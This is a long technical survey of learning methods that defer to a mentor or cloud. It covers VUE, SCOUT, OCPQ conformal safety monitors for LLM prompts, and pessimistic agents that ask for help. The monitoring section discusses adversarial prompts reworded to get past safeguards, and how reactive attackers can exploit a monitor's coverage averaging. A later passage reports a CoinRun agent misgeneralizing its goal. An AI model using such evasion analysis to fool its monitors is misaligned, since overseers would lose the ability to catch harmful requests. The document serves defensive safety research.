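Under the √T rate, if the device handles 100 times as many inputs and the operator adjusts p, mistakes and extra abstentions each rise about tenfold, so their shares of inputs each fall to a tenth of what they were. The rate describes this growth but doesn't give a starting level. With 10 rules, the published bound on mistakes drops below 1% of inputs only after about 290 million inputs, whereas by the direct count the average is below 1% at 100,000.

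A rate that looks better can also come with a worse number. Gangrade and colleagues' second algorithm, VUE-PROD, follows a randomly chosen surviving rule and favors rules that abstain less. If the inputs come from an unchanging source, its bound on average mistakes, 8 ln(T) ln(NT)/p, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. For the 10 rules in the example, however, it comes to about 127,000 mistakes in 100,000 inputs. (A third version, which lowers a rule's weight after a mistake instead of removing it, has a slower rate of T^(2/3).)

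### When every useful rule is sometimes wrong

Comparing the device with an error-free rule is a problem if every useful rule makes some mistakes, because the only error-free rule is then the one that abstains on everything, and VUE moves toward it. At a p of 1%, a rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs is removed after 10,000 inputs on average. One observed error at a confidence of 0.93 would remove all nine thresholds, and the device would then send every later input to the cloud, which an operator who can accept 1% errors wouldn't want.

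Gangrade and colleagues relaxed step 4 in their experiments because none of the rules was error-free. After n labels, the device removed a rule only if it had been wrong more than εn + √(2εn) times, where ε is the tolerated error rate. With ε at 1% and 100 labels, three mistakes are enough to remove a rule. Their theorems don't cover this relaxed version. The algorithm in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) similarly drops a component predictor only after a fixed number of mistakes.

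They tested it on two tasks with 600 rules each. In the first, the device classified small photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten kinds of object and got the true label when it abstained. In the second, it identified six gases using 8 sensors, and a model with all 16 sensors stood in for the cloud. That model's answer served as the label even when it was wrong. Its accuracy was about 87%, according to the paper's appendix.

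Over 4,000 inputs, the coin flips led to only about 116 random abstentions. The device abstained about as often as the rule with the fewest mistakes, or less often. But it also made more mistakes than that rule, which makes the comparison favorable to the device. Gangrade and colleagues therefore also compared it with the rule that abstained least while making no more mistakes than the device. The device's extra abstentions relative to this second rule stayed small and seemed to grow like √T.

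A shorter test with 500 inputs varied p from 1.5% to 28.5% and ε from 0.1% to 4.6%. The results came close to what the same rules could have achieved if all labels had been known in advance. At the settings with the most mistakes, the device got about 50 of the 500 photos and about 120 of the 500 gas readings wrong. Raising ε led to more mistakes and fewer abstentions, as expected. The effect of p was less regular, and an intermediate value worked best for each ε. How a device could find good settings while it is running remains an open question.

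The theory can't explain these results, because for 600 rules and 4,000 inputs the bound for VUE-PROD is above 60,000 mistakes, far more than the number of inputs. The researchers also shuffled the inputs, so the tests don't show how the relaxed version would perform under a shift.

### The opposite feedback

In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) study a learner that sees the label only when it answers. One of their examples, a voice assistant that can say it doesn't understand, is in the same position as the rated chatbot.

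They combine mistakes and abstentions into a single loss, counting 1 for each mistake and a fixed amount c for each abstention. For K rules and T inputs, their algorithm EXP3-ABS has an expected regret of at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K). With 10 rules, 100,000 inputs and a c of 0.1, the bound is about 680. Regret of that size could come from 680 extra mistakes, 6,800 extra abstentions or a mixture of the two, whereas Gangrade and colleagues limit each separately.

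Missing labels can bias this learner too. Suppose half of all inputs are hard. Rule A abstains on the hard inputs, while rule B answers everything and gets half of the hard ones wrong. While the learner follows A, it gets labels only for easy inputs, which B always gets right. B therefore appears to make no mistakes, although its true error rate is 25%. Cortes and colleagues designed another algorithm, UCB-GT, to avoid this bias.

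Their learner would detect the problem soon after it began to follow B, because it gets a label every time it answers. A device that gets labels only from the cloud would answer the hard inputs, receive no labels for them, and continue to treat B as reliable until a random abstention exposed a mistake.

### Learning from doubtful patients

Two newer papers return to the setting where labels arrive only on deferral. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) considers language-model systems that either call a costly expert or guess without feedback. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) considers a hospital that can test a patient for a disease or predict the result from symptoms, and that learns the true result only if it tests.

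Unlike VUE, their method, SCOUT, allows for a target error rate above zero. It keeps wrong predictions below a share α of all patients so far, at every point in the run, with probability at least 1 − δ. It also does no random testing. It can do without because it assumes that the chance of disease follows a logistic curve,

1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a weighted sum of the patient's features and the weights are unknown. A z far from zero means a clear case. If the hospital predicts the likelier outcome, its chance of being wrong is 1/(1 + e^|z|).

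SCOUT tests patients whose z is close to zero. It estimates the weights from the test results, and it estimates the mix of patients from the features of all patients, tested or not. It uses both estimates to work out how close to zero z must be for a test to be worthwhile, then adds a margin for their uncertainty. The curve has the same weights for everyone, so the results from doubtful patients also give the error rate for clear cases, which aren't tested.

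SCOUT orders more tests than a hospital that already knows the weights and the mix of patients would, and the number of extra tests grows roughly as √T. In simulations, SCOUT's error rate began far below the target and rose toward it without exceeding it.

Here too, the actual numbers are less encouraging than the rate. The analysis restricts z to between −1 and 1, so each prediction has at least a 27% chance of being wrong, even for the clearest patient. To hold errors to 5% of all patients, the hospital must therefore test at least 81% of them. The safety margins in the proof are also so wide that, with two features, a 10% target and 95% confidence, SCOUT would test every one of the first ten million patients. Baharav and colleagues describe several practical simplifications for the simulations.

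The guarantee also depends on the logistic curve being right for patients whom the hospital never tests. Suppose a new variant of the disease causes no fever, so that infected patients look clearly healthy. SCOUT would send them home untested, and the test results from uncertain cases could look the same as before. Random tests at rate p would reveal the first such patient after about 1/p mistakes, as in VUE. But one sick patient wouldn't prove the model wrong, because the model already predicts that some patients who look healthy are sick. The hospital would need enough random tests to show that more of these patients are sick than the curve predicts.

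## A safety monitor that never learns whether its own verdicts were right

A company can screen users' prompts to a large language model with a monitor that needs little compute, such as a small classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The monitor handles most prompts itself and escalates some to a human or a stronger model. If it passes a harmful prompt, it may never get a label that shows the mistake. Skalse and colleagues study a strict version of this problem, in which the monitor can either give a verdict or ask for the right label (a query) in each round, but not both.

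The device that Gangrade and colleagues studied also got labels only when it deferred a case, but it was meant to make almost no mistakes. Skalse and colleagues accept a steady share of mistakes. Their method, OCPQ (online conformal prediction with queries), is designed to keep coverage above a chosen level while making the prediction sets as small as possible.

The monitor's verdict is a prediction set that contains every label whose probability is within a threshold m of the highest. Suppose the classifier gives a prompt a 60% probability of being safe, 30% of asking for private information and 10% of spreading misinformation. With m at 0.2, the set contains only "safe". At 0.4 it also contains the privacy label, and at 0.6 it contains all three.

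If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", m sets a deferral threshold. The set contains a single label only when the classifier's confidence is above (1 + m)/2, so an m of 0.6 gives a threshold of 0.80. An operator could send the prompts that get both labels to a mentor, but OCPQ doesn't learn from the mentor's labels on them, only from queries that it makes at random.

### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring is the theory of repeated games in which players may not see their own payoffs. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, describe such a game with two tables, each with a row for every action and a column for every possible outcome. One table gives the player's loss, and the other the signal the player receives. The player knows both tables but doesn't see the outcome.

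One example is a shop that sets a price for each customer. If the price is no higher than the customer's private maximum, the customer buys and the shop loses the difference. If the price is higher, the shop loses a fixed amount. The shop sees only whether the customer bought, so after a sale it doesn't know how much more the customer would have paid.

The two tables determine how fast regret must grow in the worst case. There are only four possibilities:

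| Kind of game | Regret over T rounds | How the player can compare two rival actions |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Zero | No need, because one action is always best |
| Easy | Grows like √T | By playing actions that cost little |
| Hard | Grows like T^(2/3) | Only by playing a clearly worse action |
| Hopeless | Grows like T | Not at all |

The descriptions in the last column follow *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023), which explains the classes by how much a learner must give up to get information. Bartók and colleagues proved the classification for most finite games, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed it in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018). The shop's pricing problem belongs to the hard class.

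The monitor's problem is also a hard game, in which the actions are the available thresholds and the query. In bandit and semi-bandit methods, such as the one in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, every prediction produces some feedback, but the monitor's predictions produce none. A query reveals the label but earns no reward, while in every round at least one threshold would have earned some. Querying is therefore never the best action, but it is the only source of information, and the game would be hopeless without it.

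### Label-efficient prediction

OCPQ adapts a method from label-efficient prediction, a problem first proposed by Helmbold and Panizza. A forecaster guesses in every round but sees the true value only if it asks, and it can ask only a limited number of times. In *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) bound the regret of a forecaster that asks at random and uses each answer to update its estimate for every rule it could have followed. The bound is roughly proportional to T/√n for T rounds and n requests, so four times as many requests halve it.

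Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) showed in an earlier version that the average regret per round shrinks to zero even if the number of requests grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. This result describes a limit, so an operator can't use it to decide how many labels to request. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, and 14 labels can't separate a good rule from a slightly worse one.

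Their forecaster can guess and ask for the label in the same round, but the monitor has to give up its verdict to get a label, so each query also uses up a round.

### How OCPQ works

The operator chooses a list of thresholds that includes 0 and 1, a query probability ε, a learning rate η and a number β between 0 and 1 that sets how much coverage matters. A threshold m earns the reward

R = 1 − m(1 − β)

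if its set contains the right label, and nothing otherwise. With β at 0.9, a correct set earns 1 at a threshold of 0 but only 0.9 at a threshold of 1, which lists every label. A query earns nothing.

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Give every threshold a score of zero.
2. In each round, toss a coin that comes up heads with probability ε.
3. On heads, query the label and output no set. Work out the reward R that each threshold would have earned, and add 1 − (1 − R)/ε to its score.
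4. On tails, draw a threshold with probability proportional to exp(η × score) and output its set. Add 1 to every score.

Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the probabilities in step 4, so OCPQ learns only from queries. The expected addition to a threshold's score in any round is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (1 − (1 − R)/ε) = R.

Each score therefore equals, on average, the total reward the threshold would have earned, including in rounds without a label. Step 3 applies inverse probability weighting to the shortfall in reward, 1 − R. Weighting R itself would also give the right average, but step 3 never adds more than 1 to a score, which the proof of the regret bound requires.

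With 10,000 rounds and six thresholds, the recommended settings are an ε of 4.6% and an η of about 0.0029. OCPQ makes about 464 queries, and each missing unit of reward counts 21.5 times. If a query shows that a threshold would have missed the right label, that threshold's weight falls by about 6%. OCPQ therefore moves away from a threshold only after many observed misses, whereas VUE removes a rule after one.

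### Choosing β

β isn't a coverage target, because OCPQ moves toward whichever threshold earns the most. Suppose the six thresholds would have the following coverage on some stream of prompts:

| Threshold | Coverage | Average reward with β = 0.75 | Average reward with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 0.817 | 0.843 |
| 0.4 | 91% | **0.819** | 0.874 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 0.808 | 0.893 |
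| 0.8 | 98% | 0.784 | **0.902** |
| 1 | 100% | 0.750 | 0.900 |

The best threshold covers 91% of prompts when β is 0.75 and 98% when β is 0.9. When β is 0.5, the best threshold is 0, so the monitor would always give the classifier's top label. In their image tests, Skalse and colleagues found that the best threshold was either 0 or 1 for many values of β. An operator may therefore need labels to test several values of β and find a useful compromise.

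### The regret bound

Regret here is the total reward of the best single threshold minus the total reward of OCPQ. Its expected value is at most

ln|M|/η + εT + (η/ε)T

where |M| is the number of thresholds. The first term is the cost of starting without knowing which threshold is best. The second is the reward lost to queries, and the third comes from noise in the estimated rewards. Setting ε to T^(−1/3) and η to T^(−2/3) × √(ln|M|) balances them and gives

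T^(2/3) × (2√(ln|M|) + 1).

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. After n queries, a learner can't reliably distinguish two thresholds whose average rewards differ by less than about 1/√n. Choosing the wrong one may lose T/√n in reward over a run of T rounds, and the queries lose another n. With 10,000 rounds, the total loss is about 1,100 for 100 queries, 930 for 464 queries and 2,700 for 2,500 queries. The two losses are equal when n is T^(2/3), and the total then grows in proportion to T^(2/3). The classification of games implies that no method can make the loss grow more slowly in the worst case.

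More general algorithms can still improve on OCPQ by a constant factor. Skalse and colleagues used simulated data to compare OCPQ with ExO, an algorithm for any partial monitoring game. ExO had lower regret, but it solves an optimization problem in every round, and with six thresholds that problem has 350 variables. ExO also has no simple formula for its regret bound or number of queries, so an operator couldn't calculate a coverage guarantee in advance.

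### From regret to coverage

The coverage guarantee follows from a comparison with the threshold of 1. Its set always contains the right label, so it earns β in every round and βT in total. The best threshold earns at least as much. OCPQ's total reward is therefore at least βT minus its regret. OCPQ earns a reward only when it outputs a set that contains the right label, and never more than 1, so its total reward can't exceed the number of such rounds. Dividing by T gives

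coverage ≥ β − regret/T.

The table shows how far below β the guaranteed coverage can fall with six thresholds. The third column applies to expected coverage, and the last gives a limit that a single run meets with 95% probability.

| Rounds | Queries | Shortfall in expected coverage | Shortfall in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 464 (4.6%) | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 2,154 (2.2%) | 0.08 | 0.26 |
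| 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 50,000,000 | 136,000 (0.3%) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The expected shortfall is about 3.7 divided by the square root of the number of queries. OCPQ thus follows the same square-root rule as the other weighted methods, and it needs about 50 million rounds to bring the shortfall down to 0.01 because it can query so few of them. These settings also require the operator to know the number of rounds in advance. If the monitor runs indefinitely, OCPQ can restart with a doubled horizon each time the old one runs out, but this multiplies the regret bound by up to 2.7. The shortfall at 10,000 rounds would then be 0.46.

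Coverage here is the share of all rounds in which the monitor output a set containing the right label, so every query counts as a miss. The guarantee is therefore stricter than the one for the robot arm, whose target also covered steps on which the teacher was in control. If coverage is 85% and the monitor queried 4.6% of prompts, 89% of its sets contained the right label. For a monitor with only two labels and β at 0.9, the bound allows wrong verdicts on an expected 22% of the first 10,000 prompts, which is too many for most safety uses. An operator using OCPQ at that scale would be relying on its measured performance, which is better than the bound.

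The size of the sets has no similar guarantee. If the right label is always the one the classifier ranks as least likely, a monitor can achieve high coverage only by including almost every label in its sets.

### Querying the doubtful cases

It may seem wasteful to spend queries at random when the monitor could spend them on prompts it finds doubtful. Skalse and colleagues therefore analyze a version in which the query probability can depend on the prompt and on everything that happened earlier. With q_t as the probability in round t, the regret bound becomes the expected value of

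ln|M|/η + (sum of q_t) + η × (sum of 1/q_t).

For a given number of queries, the last sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. If the monitor queries half of the prompts at 1% and the other half at 9%, it makes as many queries as it would at a flat 5%, but the average of 1/q_t rises from 20 to about 56.

A flat query rate is safest because the errors could be anywhere. Suppose a monitor is wrong on 18% of the prompts it finds doubtful and 2% of the others, with equal numbers of each. Querying 7.5% of the doubtful prompts and 2.5% of the others estimates the total number of errors with about a fifth less variance than a flat 5%. But if attackers learn to write harmful prompts that look clear to the monitor, and the two error rates swap, the variance is nearly twice that of the flat rate.

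The proof shows that a flat rate gives the lowest upper bound on regret, but not that it gives the lowest regret. The classification of games partly addresses this by showing that no querying strategy can achieve a better growth rate. On less adversarial data, adaptive querying can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023), Castro, Hellström and van Erven simulated an adaptive forecaster with 50,000 rounds and 225 rules. Its regret was only slightly higher than that of a forecaster that saw every label, although it requested far fewer.

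### Harmful prompts in disguise

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts with safety labels. It includes ordinary prompts and adversarial ones, which are reworded to get a request past a safeguard. The monitor had to choose among 14 labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. Its classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, which the researchers trained on 10,719 ordinary prompts and no adversarial ones.

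On a separate test set, the classifier's top label was right for 78.5% of ordinary prompts and 59.1% of adversarial ones. Its macro-F1 over both kinds of prompt was only 0.39. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, so the classifier was much worse at recognizing some risks than its overall accuracy suggests.

OCPQ then processed 8,584 ordinary prompts and, in a separate run, 6,404 adversarial ones. It requested labels for about 5% of each, or roughly 420 and 345 prompts. Over ten repetitions, average coverage stayed above the theoretical bound, but the adversarial prompts required larger sets for the same coverage.

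With β at 0.75, increasing the number of thresholds from 8 to 64 cut the average set for adversarial prompts from 5.75 labels to 2.99, but coverage also fell from 77.6% to 72.1%. Going beyond 64 thresholds changed little. Coverage counts queries as misses, so at 72.1% coverage, about 76% of the sets contained the right label. Even a set of three labels may be of little use to an operator deciding whether to block a prompt, because it can contain "safe" along with two kinds of risk.

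Skalse and colleagues also compared OCPQ with Gibbs and Candès's adaptive conformal inference, which saw the label after every prediction. That method also had 2,141 ordinary prompts for calibration and could set its threshold to any value, whereas OCPQ chose from 32. As one would expect, it produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but they describe the gap as surprisingly small.

The order of the prompts may partly explain this. The researchers shuffled each stream, so the mix of prompts stayed the same throughout. A few hundred random labels can then identify a good threshold, and a method that adjusts after every label has little change to track. The test shows that OCPQ can cope with prompts unlike those in its training data, but not how quickly it would respond if users switched from ordinary to adversarial prompts during a run.

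A test with images did include such a change, from 10,000 normal pictures to 20,000 distorted ones. Coverage fell but soon recovered. Recovery could take longer in other cases, because OCPQ's scores accumulate from the first round. Suppose a tight threshold scores 0.1 more per round than a wide one for 5,000 rounds, then 0.3 less. Its 500-point lead would take about 1,667 more rounds to disappear.

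### Aiming closer to the target

In most of these tests, coverage was well above the guaranteed level, so the sets were larger than necessary. The adaptive version of OCPQ tries to correct this by changing β. It divides the run into periods, each as long as all the earlier ones together. At the start of a period, it estimates the coverage so far and sets

β = 2 × target − coverage so far,

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the target is 80% and coverage has been 90%, β for the next period is 0.7, because 90% in the first half and 70% in the second would average 80%.

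The coverage estimate also has to come from queries. When a label arrives, the software calculates how likely OCPQ would have been to output a set containing it, given the current threshold probabilities, and weights the result by 1/ε. This works even though OCPQ output no set in that round.

The bound on the shortfall from the target is about 63% of the earlier bound, or 0.11 after 10,000 rounds, plus a correction for the limits on β. If the target is 90% and coverage in the first half was 70%, β would have to be 1.1 to make up the difference. It can't go above 1, so coverage over the whole run falls another five percentage points short. In tests on distorted images and handwritten digits, the adaptive version came closer to its targets and produced smaller sets, especially on the harder data. Coverage is still not guaranteed to settle at the target.

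The correction also offsets good results with worse ones. A monitor that beat its target in the first half of the year can fall short of it in the second half and still have the right average. An operator who cares about the safety of each month's users could keep β fixed and accept the larger sets.

### Attackers who react

The guarantees assume that the stream of prompts is fixed in advance. Whoever wrote it may know the classifier, the algorithm and the target, but can't adapt it to what the monitor does. But a real attacker whose prompt is blocked can rephrase it until a version gets through, then send that version again.

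The bound on expected coverage should hold even if an attacker chooses each prompt after seeing all the earlier verdicts, because it depends only on the comparison with the threshold of 1, which earns β in every round whatever the prompts are. As long as the attacker can't predict the next coin toss, the estimated rewards for that round are still right on average. The comparison with the best threshold in hindsight is harder to interpret, because the attacker would have sent different prompts under a different threshold. An attacker could therefore make the monitor's sets larger than they need to be.

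Averaging is a more serious weakness. If an attacker sends 100 of 10,000 prompts and the monitor is wrong about all of them, coverage falls by only one percentage point. The random queries give some protection. With ε at 4.6%, the monitor queries about five of the 100, and the chance that it queries none is below 1%. A person who reads those five prompts may recognize the attack even though it hardly affects the threshold.

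### Why the rate is T^(2/3) here and √T for VUE

VUE also gets labels only by abstaining, yet its mistakes and extra abstentions both grow like √T. When the number of rounds T increases 1,000-fold, √T grows about 32-fold and T^(2/3) grows 100-fold. Gangrade and colleagues point out that a standard analysis of their problem would suggest T^(2/3) as well. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of success.

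| | VUE | OCPQ |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule for comparison | Never wrong, but may abstain often | Never queries, but may be wrong often |
| Effect of one observed mistake | Rules out the rule that made it | Slightly lowers a threshold's weight |
| Cost of asking for a label | None if the ideal rule would also abstain | One lost round, every time |

The first difference determines how many labels a learner needs. VUE can reject a rule after one mistake, but OCPQ has to compare thresholds that are all sometimes wrong. If one threshold is wrong 10% of the time and another 11%, and their mistakes are unrelated, OCPQ needs about 7,500 labels to reduce the standard error of the difference to half a percentage point.

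Second, VUE can get those labels without falling behind its ideal rule, because that rule also abstains on hard inputs. OCPQ's ideal threshold outputs a set in every round, so each query puts OCPQ further behind it. The ideal rule in label-efficient prediction never abstains either, and for that setting Gangrade and colleagues give T^(2/3) as the lowest rate at which label requests and extra mistakes can grow together.

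VUE moves toward deferring everything when every useful threshold is sometimes wrong, so its lower rate doesn't make it the better choice for a safety monitor.

OCPQ's accounting gives an agent no credit for a query, which is arguably too harsh when the agent has a mentor who then decides the case correctly. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives that credit. Its learner also gets feedback only when it queries, but each query tells it the best action for that round. With k queries over T rounds, its regret bound can scale as T²/k² instead of the usual T/√k. For six actions, a million rounds and 100,000 queries, this reduces the bound from about 12,000 to about 360.

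How much this helps depends on how valuable the mentor's time is. If a query counts as much as a mistake, the combined total is roughly k + T²/k². This is lowest when k is close to T^(2/3), and the total again grows at that rate. If the mentor's time is less valuable, the agent can make more queries and far fewer mistakes.

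## Agents that learn only from a mentor's actions

A safety monitor that passes a harmful prompt can still do better on the next one, but other mistakes are permanent. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, and a surgical robot shouldn't learn which cuts are safe by trying them all. An agent that could make permanent mistakes has to learn which actions are dangerous without taking them, and it can do this by deferring to a mentor and watching what the mentor does.

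### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent of this kind. The agent starts with a list of world-models and a list of mentor-models. Each world-model is a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from which actions, and each mentor-model is a hypothesis about how the mentor chooses actions. The agent gives every model a probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule. All expected rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

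At each step, the agent decides as follows:

1. Take the most probable world-models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of the probability.
2. Find the plan whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models. Call that worst-case reward Y.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and work out the reward X that this mentor would earn in this world.
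4. Draw a random positive number Z, for instance between 0 and 2. Defer if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero. Otherwise, follow the plan.

Suppose β is 0.95 and three world-models have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. The first two have a combined probability of 96%, so the agent ignores the third. A bold plan would earn 0.8 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while a cautious plan would earn 0.6 and 0.5. The agent prefers the cautious plan because its worst case is better, and Y is that worst-case value, 0.5. If the agent draws the first world-model and a mentor who follows the bold plan, X is 0.8. The agent defers if Z is below the difference of 0.3, which has a probability of 15%. If the mentor follows the bold plan a few times and it goes well, the second model becomes less probable. Once the first model alone has a probability above 95%, the agent follows the bold plan by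 itself.

The agent sees an observation and a reward after every step, whether it or the mentor chose the action, and uses them to update the world-models. It updates the mentor-models only on deferred steps, because those are the only steps where it sees what the mentor does. After an autonomous action, it sees the outcome but not whether the mentor would have acted differently.

If the lists contain the true world and the mentor's true policy, the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety guarantee. Take any event that hasn't happened yet and that a computer could recognize within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes it first, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

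(1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the initial probability of the true world-model. The constant c compares w with the initial probability of an altered copy, which matches the true model until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, the evidence fits both models equally well, so the copy never loses ground to the original. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event immediately has a worst-case reward of zero. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

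The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million and c is 0.1, keeping the probability below 1% requires a β of 0.999999999. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action would help, because the agent could start with a much better idea of the world. With w at 50%, a β of 0.9995 is enough.

Cohen and Hutter don't say how soon the agent reaches the mentor's level, and computing its decisions is infeasible except for very simple lists of models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites a stronger result for a later agent that imitates its mentor pessimistically. The cubes of this agent's probability of asking for help at each step have a finite sum over infinite time, so the expected number of requests in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). The paper still lists the continuing need for human oversight as a possible drawback.

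A deferral probability p that falls to zero is a problem for recalibration, because the weight 1/p on each of the mentor's answers grows without limit. p is exactly zero whenever no pair of models gives an X above Y. As the agent becomes self-sufficient, its operator loses the ability to check how often the mentor would have acted differently.

### When nobody sees the danger

The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) never observes how dangerous its actions were. The reason for this assumption is that a safe outcome reveals little about the risk, as when a driver overtakes on a blind bend and gets home safely. In each round, the agent's action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of avoiding it throughout the run. The agent learns only by querying the mentor, who shows it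 what to do in the current situation.

Regret here is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. This difference has to shrink to zero, which is a much stricter goal than a low average per round. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe per round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds.

Something has to replace the missing labels, and Plaut and colleagues use similarity between situations. Their assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

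|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there. The constant L limits how fast the risk grows with distance.

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent queries the mentor shrinks to zero, there are problems on which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Their example places situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. The wrong action carries a small risk that peaks in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges, so local generalization holds.

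With 10,000 sections and an L of 1, the risk that a mistake causes catastrophe peaks at 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds gets no label for at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, which adds up to about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

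The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many patterns of answers a class can produce. With the VC dimension, situations must also not be too concentrated in one place. The example breaks the simplicity condition because the number of sections can grow with the length of the run. A simple policy class isn't enough on its own either, because without local generalization a single mistake could be fatal, and no agent can avoid all mistakes without constant queries.

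### Testing whether a situation is familiar

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the algorithm that keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In each round, the agent draws a policy by weight and measures the distance from the current situation to the nearest stored one in which the mentor took the action that policy proposes. If the distance is greater than a limit ε, the agent queries the mentor, copies the mentor's action and stores the case. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The agent also queries at random with a fixed probability. After each of these random queries, it multiplies the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor by about 0.37 relative to the others.

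The paper uses spots on X-rays to explain similarity. A 3.1 mm spot probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3 mm one. Suppose the mentor ordered a biopsy for a 3 mm spot but not for a 1.2 mm spot, the distance limit ε is 0.5 mm, and a new patient has a 3.1 mm spot. If the agent proposes a biopsy, the nearest case where the mentor ordered one is 0.1 mm away, so the agent acts. If it proposes no biopsy, the nearest case where the mentor ordered none is 1.9 mm away, so it asks the mentor. The actions have to match because local generalization only covers what the mentor did in similar cases.

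The random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits the risk each mistake adds. With one feature, a million steps and the recommended settings, the agent makes about 32,000 random queries and ε is 0.001. For a very simple policy class and an L of 1, the bound allows roughly 330 mistakes, leaving out constant factors, each adding a risk of at most 1 in 1,000. The total added risk could therefore be as high as about a third, so even in this easy case a million steps aren't enough to guarantee much safety.

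The 2024 paper compares the agent and the mentor on the same situations, whatever the agent did before. In the 2025 paper, actions determine what happens next, and there are no resets. One first action might lead to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some definitions of regret compare the agent with an ideal policy only from the states that the agent reaches. By that standard, an agent stuck in the low-reward state does perfectly, because no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor in the same place as the agent and let it follow its own path, so the stuck agent accumulates regret at nearly every step.

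They divide this regret into two parts: choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches, and reaching worse states in the first place. Local generalization now also has to apply to where actions lead, so that the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states. The total regret over T steps is then at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe. For n features, both the total regret and the number of queries grow roughly like

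T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The earlier algorithm's queries grow slightly faster, like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table shows what these rates mean if all constant factors are 1.

| Features | Steps with a query in a run of a million, 2024 algorithm | The same, 2025 algorithm | Length of run for 10% queries, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10^22 |
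| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10^202 |

Most of these queries are random, and the agent needs so many because the space of situations is hard to cover with stored examples. With n features, covering it takes about (1/ε)^n examples. As n grows, ε has to grow too to keep this number manageable, so each mistake can do more harm. The agent then has to make fewer mistakes, which takes more random queries. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they expect that starting with a set of recorded cases would help a lot.

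The random queries give this algorithm an advantage over Cohen and Hutter's agent. The probability of a random query stays the same throughout a run, so every autonomous action has some chance of being labeled and overlap holds. With one feature and a million steps, an operator could estimate how often the agent's actions differ from the mentor's by giving each random query a weight of about 32, the same weight the proof uses.

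### A similarity measure that ignores the coin

The theory requires a distance measure that separates situations whenever the right action differs. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In the example of the thousand cases, if customers start asking about a new product in familiar words, a measure based on wording puts the new questions close to old ones. The agent then copies old answers that no longer apply.

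*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in CoinRun, a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

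The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure of its action, and tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 test levels. Help always improved the results, even when the agent rarely asked. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. The researchers had set the thresholds from the training levels so that, for instance, the lowest 20% of confidence values would trigger a request. The agent asked for help at almost exactly the same rate on the test levels, so its overall confidence hardly reflected the change from training to test levels.

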